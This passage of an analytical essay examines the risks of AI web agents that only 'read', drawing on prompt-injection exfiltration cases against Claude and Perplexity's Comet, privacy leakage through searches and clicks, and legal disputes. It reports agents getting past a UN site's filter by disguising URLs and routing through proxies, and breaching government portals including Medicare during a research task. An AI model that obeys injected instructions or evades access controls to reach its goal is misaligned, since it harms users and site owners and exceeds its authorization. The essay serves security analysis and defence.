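Rehberger described a version of this trick in 2023, with one page for each letter and digit. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he notes that a larger blog probably already has 36 suitable pages in a search index, and that an attacker could use thousands. The trick is harder in practice because a browser may reuse a saved copy of a page without contacting the site again, and requests may arrive out of order. Rehberger suggests making it harder still by stopping the agent from opening the same URL twice in a session.

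That would slow an attacker down, but perhaps by less than expected. If the requests arrive in order, ten different pages out of the 64 are enough for the 16-digit number. If the order is lost completely, 20 different pages are enough, because there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose 20 pages from 64. These figures hold only if the model applies the attacker's code without mistakes. A real model would make some, especially with thousands of pages to keep track of, and the attack in *Silent Egress* failed more often with just four pieces.

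Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got private information out of Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant, even though its fetch tool could not open URLs that Claude had composed. The tool could open links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and a pretext for an AI system to spell out its user's name. By following these links letter by letter, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

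Anthropic said it had already found the weakness, and it has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's documentation had warned of a "residual risk" from the start. Paul's site would also have satisfied WebGPT's restriction to existing links, because Claude only followed links already on his pages.

Banning composed URLs is still worth doing, since it reduces what one request can convey from hundreds of bytes to a few bits. But one bit is enough to reveal some secrets, such as whether a company plans to bid for a rival, and an agent's choice between two pages can convey that bit. To close the channel entirely, a developer would have to ensure that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the private data, a condition computer scientists call noninterference.

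### What ordinary searches give away

An agent can also leak private information when nobody is attacking it, because its questions reveal something about the person it works for.

Gurung and colleagues give the example of an agent working for a company, Lee's Market. It searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth in 2020, although the answer is in a private document. It then searches for the year Instagram's share of something was 15%. Each query looks innocent, but someone who sees all three can guess that the company's traffic grew 15%. The researchers call this the mosaic effect, an older term for combining pieces of information that reveal little separately.

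One study measured how much an agent's web queries reveal about private documents. It used 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer becomes part of the next question. Most chains mix the private documents of three fictional companies with public web pages. A second AI model received only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, did the research, the second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of the tasks.

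Telling the agent to be careful reduced the leakage rate to 25.5%, mostly because the agent made fewer searches. With other models, the same warning ranged from very helpful to nearly useless. Training the agent only to do the task better raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised the leakage rate to 51.8%, because the trained agent searched more and gave the observer more queries to learn from. This is worrying for developers, who would normally train an agent to succeed and might never check what its queries reveal.

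The team also trained the agent with a penalty for leaks. Leakage fell to 6.5%, and the success rate was 58.1%, nearly as high as with training for success alone. The agent still searched the web more than it had before training, but it named the company in 16.8% of searches, down from 42.9%.

Those percentages depend on the observer. When Gurung and colleagues repeated part of the test with Claude Opus 4.7 as the observer and judge, the original agent's leakage rate on the same 100 tasks rose from 38.3% to 52.0%, and the more discreet agent's from 7.3% to 14.3%. However, the team designed the tasks to encourage leaks, and the observer saw every query from a single task without any other traffic. A search company handling many users at once might find it harder to piece the information together.

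Agents also reveal information about users through what they click. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents background about invented users, only some of it relevant to the purchase. One user, for example, needed glucose test strips and was also divorced. The agents shopped on the real Amazon and eBay sites in 1,080 runs covering three OpenAI models and two agent frameworks. Clicking a category for divorced people reveals the same fact as typing "divorced" into the search box, and on most shopping sites that click sends an ordinary GET request.

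Roh and colleagues report that agents disclosed users' private details five times as often through clicks and navigation as through typed text. That ratio comes from GPT-4o using one of the frameworks on Amazon, with 905 explicit disclosures through behaviour and 182 through text. If implied disclosures are included, the ratio falls below two to one, and on eBay the same agent disclosed more through text. The AI model that counted the disclosures had access to the users' private details, so it may have counted hints that a real shop would miss. But disclosures occurred in every combination of model, framework and site.

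Warning the agent didn't help here either. In a small test with 13 invented users, telling it to ignore irrelevant information raised its disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent saw them worked much better, and in most cases the agent also completed more purchases.

Someone who sees no queries or full URLs, such as an internet provider, can still learn a lot from which sites an agent contacts and when. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that people run on their own computers, often for privacy. A research agent may visit 70 to 140 sites for one question, so the list of sites is very informative.

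The researchers gave GPT-4o five examples of such lists paired with the questions behind them, then asked it to guess the question behind a new list. GPT-4 scored the guesses from 0 to 1. On one set of 20 test questions, the guesses averaged 0.77 for what the user wanted to do, 0.74 for the kind of source involved, and only 0.52 for the exact subject. Scores on another set were noticeably lower. The researchers also assumed that the observer watches the whole session and that the user has neither a VPN nor encrypted name lookups. Under those conditions, an observer would often learn that someone was looking for help with depression, for example, but not exactly what they had asked.

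### Would better models solve the problem?

A sensible human assistant wouldn't send an employer's password to a stranger because of instructions on a web page. One could therefore argue that the problem is models that follow such instructions, and that developers should fix the models rather than restrict web access.

An agent with a better model, one that reliably ignored instructions in web pages, would defeat Paul's site and most of the other attacks described here, but progress has been uneven. When Lan and colleagues told their agent to treat web content as data and never as commands, the attack still succeeded in two-thirds of runs. Their model was small, but The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* reports that Rehberger got a much more capable agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. Attackers can also keep trying,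 which is why Willison considers a defence that works 99% of the time a failure.

The objection has less force against ordinary searches, because nobody has fooled the agent. Some of the leakage in those searches is carelessness, and the training that penalized leaks shows that developers can get rid of much of it. The rest comes from the task itself. When a filter removed every named entity from the discreet agent's queries, leakage fell to 1.1%, but the success rate dropped from 58.1% to 52.6%. A chemist's agent checking whether anyone has patented a new compound has to include the compound in its search, even if it leaves out the company's name.

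## What logging in adds

The chemist's agent can search published patents as an anonymous visitor. To check on an application the chemist has filed but the patent office hasn't yet published, it needs the chemist's account, which may also let it amend or withdraw the application. Logging in lets an agent read more, but on most sites it also lets the agent do everything else the user can do there.

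### What a session permits

The browser sends the session cookie with an agent's requests just as it does with the user's own. The server checks only whether the account has permission for the requested action, not why the user is using the agent.

Someone who wants to return a pair of running shoes might ask an agent when they arrived. The agent opens the order history on a shopping site, using a login cookie that would also let it order more pairs with the saved card and address. Allowing only GET requests would help, but roughly one in eight of the state-changing requests that Compagna and colleagues studied used GET.

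Reading while logged in can also change the account in small ways. Webmail usually marks a message as read once it is opened, so the user may overlook a message that the agent has opened. Some messaging services also notify the sender that the recipient has seen a message, which is misleading if only the agent has.

A few sites offer something closer to read-only access. Document-sharing and accounting software often lets the owner invite someone who can view everything but not edit it, and an agent could have that kind of account. Shops and airlines rarely have an equivalent, presumably because they never had a reason to stop a logged-in customer from buying.

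A site also cannot easily give agents a more limited session than it gives people. Search Engine Journal notes that traffic from AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet is often indistinguishable from an ordinary browser visit. An agent would have to identify itself, and its developer may worry that the site will then block it.

### Tokens that can only read

Some services have a separate interface for programs, called an API, which returns data instead of pages designed for people. A program using it sends an access token, a long random value that works much like a session cookie, except that the service keeps a list of permitted actions, called scopes, for each token.

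Under OAuth, the usual standard for issuing these tokens, the user logs in on the service's own page, sees what access the program is requesting, and agrees or refuses. If the user agrees, the program receives the token but not the password. The server then checks each request from the program against the token's scopes and refuses anything outside them.

Google offers read-only permissions for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. GitHub, where programmers store code, lets a user create an access token that can read one project and change nothing. Open-banking rules in Britain and the European Union separate permission to see an account from permission to make payments, so a budgeting app can read someone's transactions without being able to spend their money.

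A read-only token is much stronger than a filter on the agent's outgoing requests. The people who built the service know which operations change data, whereas whoever writes a filter has to guess. The limit also holds however badly the model behaves. If a web page led the model to try to delete every file in a user's Drive, the server would reject the request.

Many sites have no API that ordinary users can connect to an agent, which is one reason developers give agents browsers. A browser works almost anywhere, but it gives the agent the user's full logged-in session. Even a read-only token doesn't control where information goes after the agent reads it.

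### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for power that automatically comes with every request a program makes. A session cookie gives a browser this authority. Google Web Accelerator also had it, so it could delete Backpack users' pages without anyone instructing it to.

Ambient authority is more dangerous when an outsider can influence the requests. The classic account is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. It tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

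Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there so it could record statistics on its own use. Customers could also name a file for its debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing records.

One customer gave the billing file's name as the place to write the compiler's debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

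The operating system had checked permissions correctly, but the compiler had one permission from the company, for the statistics, and another from the customer, for the customer's own files, and it could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was a system of capabilities, in which a program receives a reference to a particular file together with the right to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a right to write to the billing file, which the customer did not have.

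A logged-in agent that reads a malicious page is in much the same position as the compiler. It can act on a stranger's instruction using the user's session, and the website receives only a valid cookie. A read-only token for one service is a step towards Hardy's remedy because it gives the agent a specific right instead of all the user's rights.

But capabilities are harder to apply to a language model. Tymshare's compiler received the name of the statistics file from its programmers and the name of the debugging file from the customer, so an engineer could have attached a different right to each. A model receives the user's request and the page's text in one input, and the software around it can't reliably determine which of them led to a particular click. It is safest to assume that the agent may use any authority it has to follow any instruction it reads.

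### What someone can do by reading an inbox

An agent with a read-only token for someone's email can find a hotel reservation or summarize a long thread, but it can't send, delete or even mark messages. The token can also give the agent a way into the person's accounts on other websites, because many sites treat the ability to read a person's email as proof of being that person. They send password-reset links and one-time sign-in codes to the inbox, and anyone who has the link or code can get into the account.

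On most sites, an attacker who knows a user's email address can request a password reset without the agent's help, and the site sends the reset link to the user. If the attacker has also sent the user a message containing a prompt injection, an agent that reads both messages may send the attacker the link, for example by including it in a web address that it requests. The attacker can then choose a new password for the account.

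In this example, a stranger now controls an account that the user never connected to the agent, even though the agent changed nothing in the mailbox and the token worked as intended. The account might be with a shop, a social network or the company that hosts the user's website, and the attacker may be able to use it to get into other accounts.

The attack has practical limits. Links and codes expire, often within minutes for codes, so the agent has to read the mail before then, which is easier if it checks for new messages all day. Accounts that also require a passkey or a code from an app on the user's phone are much safer, because access to the inbox alone isn't enough to log in.

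A developer can reduce the risk by removing sign-in messages before the model sees them, or by having the user forward only relevant mail, such as travel bookings, to a separate address. Google also has a narrower Gmail scope that gives access to message headers but not message text. However, headers include the subject line, where some companies put the sign-in code.

How often such a message works depends on its content and on the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like an ordinary note about a company restructuring, but it claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails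 about a new employee process.

The 50% figure comes from one email, tested with a request that suited it, so it is not a general failure rate. It is still high for a task as routine as reading the day's mail. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, an attacker who sent five such emails would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

### The Comet demonstration

In August 2025, the browser company Brave showed how an attack could use an inbox and a logged-in browser together. The target was Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with an assistant that can open pages and act on them. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a user who opens a Reddit discussion and asks the assistant to summarize it. One comment contains hidden instructions.

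The assistant followed them, although the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. It found the user's email address in their Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a sign-in code, and read the code in the user's Gmail, where the user was already logged in. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* explains that the address and the code were enough for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account.

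Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading another site's pages, so a script on Reddit can't read someone's Gmail. The assistant got around the policy without breaking it, because it could read both sites with the user's logins and carry text from one to the other. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) concludes that such protections become irrelevant when an assistant acts with the user's privileges.

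According to the timeline in ToolsLib's *AI Security*, Brave reported the weakness on 25 July and Perplexity released a fix two days later, but the fix was incomplete. Testing on 13 August suggested that a further patch had worked. Brave published its findings a week later, and afterwards found that the weakness was still not fully fixed.

On 1 October, Brave reported that Comet could also be attacked through instructions hidden in screenshots. It also found that merely navigating to a malicious site exposed Fellou, another AI browser, to prompt injection. Brave makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing these failures. But any assistant that reads strangers' text while logged in to a user's accounts has the same problem to some degree.

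### Logged-out browsing, takeover and confirmation

Brave recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, giving it minimal permissions, and requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending email. A Brave researcher writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

Atlas launched in October 2025 with an option to run its agent logged out. In this mode, the agent's requests don't use the user's existing sessions, so a malicious page can't use the agent to read the user's mail or buy things from the user's account. Running logged out is the most dependable of the common precautions because it removes the agent's access to the user's accounts. The agent can still leak what the user has told it, though, and it can't do tasks that require a login, such as checking when the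 user's running shoes arrived.

For tasks that need an account, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, Operator, asked the user to take over the browser, type the password and hand control back, so the model never saw the password. Meta similarly says that Muse, the AI assistant it launched in September 2026, cannot see passwords or payment methods and uses them through secure storage (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

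Keeping the password from the model is worthwhile because a stolen password can work for years, and on other sites where the user has reused it, while a session eventually ends. But the agent gets the same session whoever typed the password, so hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in. Similarly, an agent that can use a payment card without seeing its number can still buy the wrong thing.

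The remaining precaution is to ask the user before a consequential step. OpenAI says an agent shouldn't take dangerous actions or transmit sensitive information silently. Its Safe Url system tries to detect when an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The system covers page visits in Atlas, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for longer investigations.

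Showing the user the exact information about to be sent is better than a vague request for permission, which people tend to approve without much thought. But someone still has to decide which steps need the user's approval. Opening an account page and then an inbox, as Comet's assistant did, looks like reading, and a browser that asked about every page would be unusable. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't report how often the refusals or Safe Url fail.

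OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and a few will succeed, so the employer limits how much money each worker can give away. This approach is sensible but difficult to apply to a login, because the website decides what a logged-in session can do, and the agent's developer usually cannot restrict it further.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

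A user can give an agent access to their account, but the account is on the site's computers. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is testing whether the agent also needs the site's permission.

The main law at issue is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute that prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the most important earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California, held that a site could revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their logins, and that a company broke the law if it continued to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter.

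Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts to browse and buy, did not identify itself as an AI agent, and violated Amazon's terms of service. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon also said that Perplexity had ignored several cease-and-desist notices and that the tool sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Amazon cited Comet's security weaknesses as evidence of harm to customers. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep customers from using Comet because AI agents don't look at Amazon's advertising.

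In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order pending the full case. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect, because the courts put it on hold while Perplexity appealed.

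On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's servers directly.

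The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. The court reached the same result under California's similar computer-access law.

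Civil-liberties groups had supported this outcome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* argues that computer-crime laws shouldn't penalize tools that automate people's access to their own information. That argument is strongest for reading. A person who may look at her own order history has a good claim to let software do it for her. A site that could forbid this would have a lot of control over how its customers use their own records.

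However, the ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. They also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks where this leaves those users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might have a claim against them.

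Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by data on its own servers. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Constantin observes that both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

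Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is therefore still open, and no court has finally decided whether a user's permission is enough.

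The August decision gives some protection to an agent that works through a browser on the user's computer. It gives much less to one that runs in a browser on its developer's servers, because those servers would contact the site themselves. Restricting such an agent to reading would not settle the legal question, because the CFAA covers obtaining information, including an order history.

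## What reading costs the sites and people on the other end

An agent that never logs in, edits nothing and reveals no secrets still uses someone else's server every time it opens a page. The HTTP standard's assurance that reading places no unusual burden on a server covers only reasonable use, and agents can open far more pages than a person would. They also sometimes keep requesting pages after a site has refused them.

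### How one question becomes hundreds of requests

To find out which European Union countries have raised their retirement age since 2020, a person might find a newspaper's summary table and stop there. An agent built for thorough research may run a separate search for each of the 27 countries and open four results each time. That comes to 108 pages, in line with the research agents that Jeong and colleagues studied. An agent using a full browser may also load dozens of images, scripts and other files per page, so the total can reach several thousand requests, though many go to other companies' servers.

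Failed requests add to this. When a page doesn't load or lacks the figure the agent is looking for, the agent may try another address on the same site, a different file format, or an outside service that fetches the page for it.

Training multiplies the traffic again. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI trains and evaluates its models on a broad set of research questions like those users might ask. In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts the same question many times. If it made 50 attempts and opened ten pages from one statistics office each time (invented numbers), the office would serve 500 pages even though nobody wanted the answer.

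### Who pays for the traffic

Most published figures on the cost of AI traffic concern bulk crawlers, which collect pages by the million, often as training data, rather than to answer someone's question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of these crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

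The gap between those two percentages comes from how Wikimedia stores its pages. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, where they are cheap to serve. A page that nobody has opened lately has to come from a main data center, which costs more. People mostly read the popular pages, while crawlers request everything. Agents looking for obscure facts probably also open many pages that are expensive to serve, but Wikimedia's figures don't show how much of the cost comes from agents.

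A 2025 report from Fastly, a company that delivers pages on behalf of other websites, separated AI crawlers from fetchers, which are programs that retrieve a page because a user has asked something. Crawlers sent about 80% of the AI requests Fastly saw, and fetchers sent the rest. But fetchers produced the sharpest peaks, including one of 39,000 requests a minute to a single site. Fastly sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to emphasize such numbers. Still, that rate, 650 requests a second, could easily overwhelm a small site, and its owner would have to pay for more capacity or block visitors, some of them human.

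In September 2026, OpenAI notified dozens of organizations, including governments and universities, whose websites its models may have hampered during evaluations, as Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. Mint later reported that OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organizations about unauthorized agent activity. These notices covered bypassed security controls as well as heavy traffic, so they don't show how many sites had trouble with load.

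### The UN statistics portal

The best-known allegation of excessive reading concerns UNCTADstat, a public statistics site run by the UN's trade and development body. The Wall Street Journal reported it, based on researcher Rowan Howard-Jones's analysis of data from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, agents associated with OpenAI sent the site more than 16,000 queries between 13 April and 19 June 2026, looking for figures on subjects such as productive capacity and trade in food. The headline of Hale's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (2026) gives the period as three months, but those dates are just over two months apart.

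Spread over 68 days, 16,000 queries is about 235 a day, or one every six minutes. An ordinary server can handle that easily, unless most of the queries arrived in a few bursts. The reports include no measurement of the burden on the UN, so the query count in the headlines may be the least worrying part of the case.

The agents' methods are more worrying. Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026) reports that the site had a filter to block certain requests, and that the agents eventually got past it. On 4 May, they began disguising part of the address, writing "Facts" as "F%61cts", where `%61` stands for the letter "a". They also sent requests through outside services, which hid where the requests came from. From 25 May, they ran scripts on a Google site that teaches programmers about security flaws.

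Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, told the newspaper that this was close to hacking but mainly extremely aggressive data collection. That seems fair, because the data was public and nobody has confirmed a breach of the UN's systems. But a site's operators may have good reasons to publish figures through one route and close another, such as the resources needed to answer certain queries. A visitor who disguises a request overrides that choice.

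OpenAI is probably responsible, but this is not fully established. Some requests contained labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, though Howard-Jones cautions that the agents' exact tasks remain unknown. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had contacted the UN. In a first check, it found that some of the activity overlapped with misbehaviour it had already investigated. It said most cases identified so far had little or no verifiable effect on the outside service. It also said it was extending its review to lower-risk behaviour, including "sending excessive numbers of queries to sites".

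### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent went further that June. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, without some of the safeguards in its public products, how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

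OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. This required no account or password, so keeping the model logged out would not have prevented the breach.

OpenAI's two main accounts of what happened next don't quite agree. In an email of 10 September, it said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. But according to IT-Online's summary of a 28 September statement, OpenAI said that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files.

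The later version's account of the credentials is more believable because it is worse for OpenAI and came after more investigation. In both versions, the agent wrote at least one file, so it did more than read. A test file does little damage by itself, but intruders commonly create one to check whether they can change things on a server, and here the agent could.

OpenAI and the Australian government both say they have found no sign that the agent accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. But the government's own systems had not detected the breach, so much of what the public knows depends on OpenAI's logs. The government's investigation is meant to find out why its systems missed the breach.

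In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government sites in unauthorized ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, lists the other three:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that a public crime map supplies to every visitor's browser, and retrieved system settings and logs.
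- At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to download settings and survey totals.
- At the Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get around the access controls failed, and what the agents did download appears to have been public.

OpenAI later added a fifth service, a New South Wales site on bushfire history. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that a model used carefully constructed queries there to work out database details that the agency hadn't meant to publish.

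### The disclosure about US government sites

OpenAI's account of its models' visits to American government sites, also from September 2026, is much milder. OpenAI confirmed that the models had read public Census Bureau data and the two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. Ekonomim's *OpenAI* reports that the company found no access to confidential information, use of agency accounts or tampering with data. A spokesperson said in CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* that the models often use government sites as authoritative sources.

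An agent that ends up with only public information may still have tried to get more. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts by AI agents. One targeted Library and Archives Canada. The other was an attempted SQL injection against a US Department of Education site. SQL injection means entering database commands where a site expects ordinary text, so that the server might run them. An attacker can often do this with a GET request by putting the commands in the values at the end of the URL.

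The researchers also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on the sites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes against explicit usage policies. They found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. Their evidence comes from two outside services that the agents used to open pages, so it doesn't cover anything an agent did directly.

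The American and Australian cases may therefore differ more in which sites had a weakness than in what the agents were willing to try. The Medicare agent was also working on a routine research question.

### Why retrieval alone can be unlawful

Retrieving data can be an offence even when the original stays where it was, because computer-crime laws protect the owner's control over who gets in. A Senate committee explained in 1986 that merely observing data counts as obtaining it under the CFAA, the statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit an offence by trying to gain access, even if the attempt fails. Australia's federal Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to "restricted data", which means data behind an access control system.

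An owner who discovers an intruder also has to find out what the intruder copied, changed or left behind. After Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email, its security staff spent days confirming and closing the weakness, with analysts working overnight. The government later set up a taskforce and a rapid review. All this work would have been necessary even if the agent had written nothing.

In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ Labs, the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting profiles anyone could view without logging in probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). An agent that opens public Census tables seems unlikely to violate it either, although a site might still have a claim under contract law or another law.

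The hard cases involve information that a server will send to anyone who makes the right request, though its owner never meant to publish it. In 2010, a program sent guessed iPad identification numbers to AT&T's website, which returned the email addresses of about 114,000 customers. A jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer for his part in this. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether the requests were unauthorized. The New South Wales crime map raises a similar question, because the bureau's server supplied the credentials and answered the requests, but the bureau presumably intended those credentials only for drawing the map.

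These offences are also hard to apply to agents, because they generally require a person who meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorized. OpenAI says it did not intend its model's actions in Australia, and nobody at the company chose the route into the Medicare portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Albanese's government warned of legal consequences, but it is unclear which law would apply. A developer that knew its agents were doing this and let them continue would have a much weaker defence.

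### Counts, charges and pages made from searches

A single request for a public page can raise a visit count or, if the agent opens a sponsored link, cost an advertiser money. One false visit hardly matters, but many can mislead the people who use these counts to decide which pages to maintain and what an advertisement is worth. In 2025, Wikimedia noticed a surge of apparently human visitors, mostly from Brazil. Many were bots built to avoid detection. After Wikimedia corrected its figures, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, a decline that the false visits had hidden.

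Some sites turn a visitor's search into a new public page. Anthropic described this in a 2026 post about testing Claude on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. When an agent typed part of a question into certain shopping sites, the sites created a permanent page with those words in the page's address and title, even if they sold nothing that matched. The sites presumably do this to attract people who later type the same words into a search engine.

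An agent can add a page to the web just by using a search box. Later agents working on the same question can find these pages and see what earlier ones searched for. Anthropic was concerned that this can contaminate the test, since a later agent may benefit from an earlier one's guesses. For a user's agent, it could turn a private question into a public page. An agent that understood the mechanism could also use searches to leave messages for other agents, much as the agents in the wiki episode did with edits.

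The outside services that agents use to fetch pages can also keep traces of their activity. The two in Cable and colleagues' study were urlquery.net, which opens suspicious addresses and reports what it finds, and a feature of the Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. Neither is intended for fetching pages for AI agents. The researchers discovered what the agents had been doing from the records these services kept.

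### Human readers do these things too

People also reload pages, click advertisements by accident and guess at web addresses. Students and journalists write short programs that download every table from a statistics office, and some of them ignore the site's rules. An agent may not add to total traffic. If it opens five pages to compare train fares and its user would otherwise have opened the same five, the railway companies are no worse off.

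This is a good reason not to treat every automated visit as abuse. Each effect is familiar, and most sites can cope when people cause it, but that is partly because people are slow and give up easily. Someone who couldn't find the figure for skin medicines in Victoria would probably have emailed the health department or written that it wasn't available. The agent instead tried a second government site before dawn and found a way in.

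Agents running on the same model also tend to behave alike. If a thousand of them look for a statistic, they are likely to choose the same authoritative source and react to a refusal in similar ways, whereas a thousand students would search in different ways and at different times. A habit that would be a nuisance in one visitor can therefore put a serious load on a site, or amount to probing many sites for weaknesses at once.

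It is also harder to find out afterwards what the agents did. A site owner can ask a student which pages their program downloaded and usually get an answer the same day. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records to learn what its agents did on other people's systems, and Mint reports that OpenAI expects the search to take months.

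## What a read-only web tool would have to guarantee

Ruling something out beforehand is much easier than searching 50 petabytes of records for it afterwards. But a developer who calls a web tool read-only could be ruling out any of three different things.

### Three meanings of read-only

The weakest sense of "read-only" is *retrieval-only*, which means the tool sends only requests labelled as retrieval, such as GET. A developer can check this by inspecting the outgoing requests, without knowing anything about the sites that receive them.

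A *change-free* tool meets a stronger condition, which is that the agent never causes a site to change the data it stores. Most people probably take "read-only" to mean this. Inspecting the messages can't establish that a tool meets this condition, because it depends on what other people's servers do.

A tool is *sealed* if nothing outside depends on what the agent chooses or knows. With a sealed tool, a site's owner could not work out which pages the agent wanted, what its user had told it, or whether it had run at all. The user doesn't count as outside, because the answer the user receives has to depend on what the agent chooses and knows.

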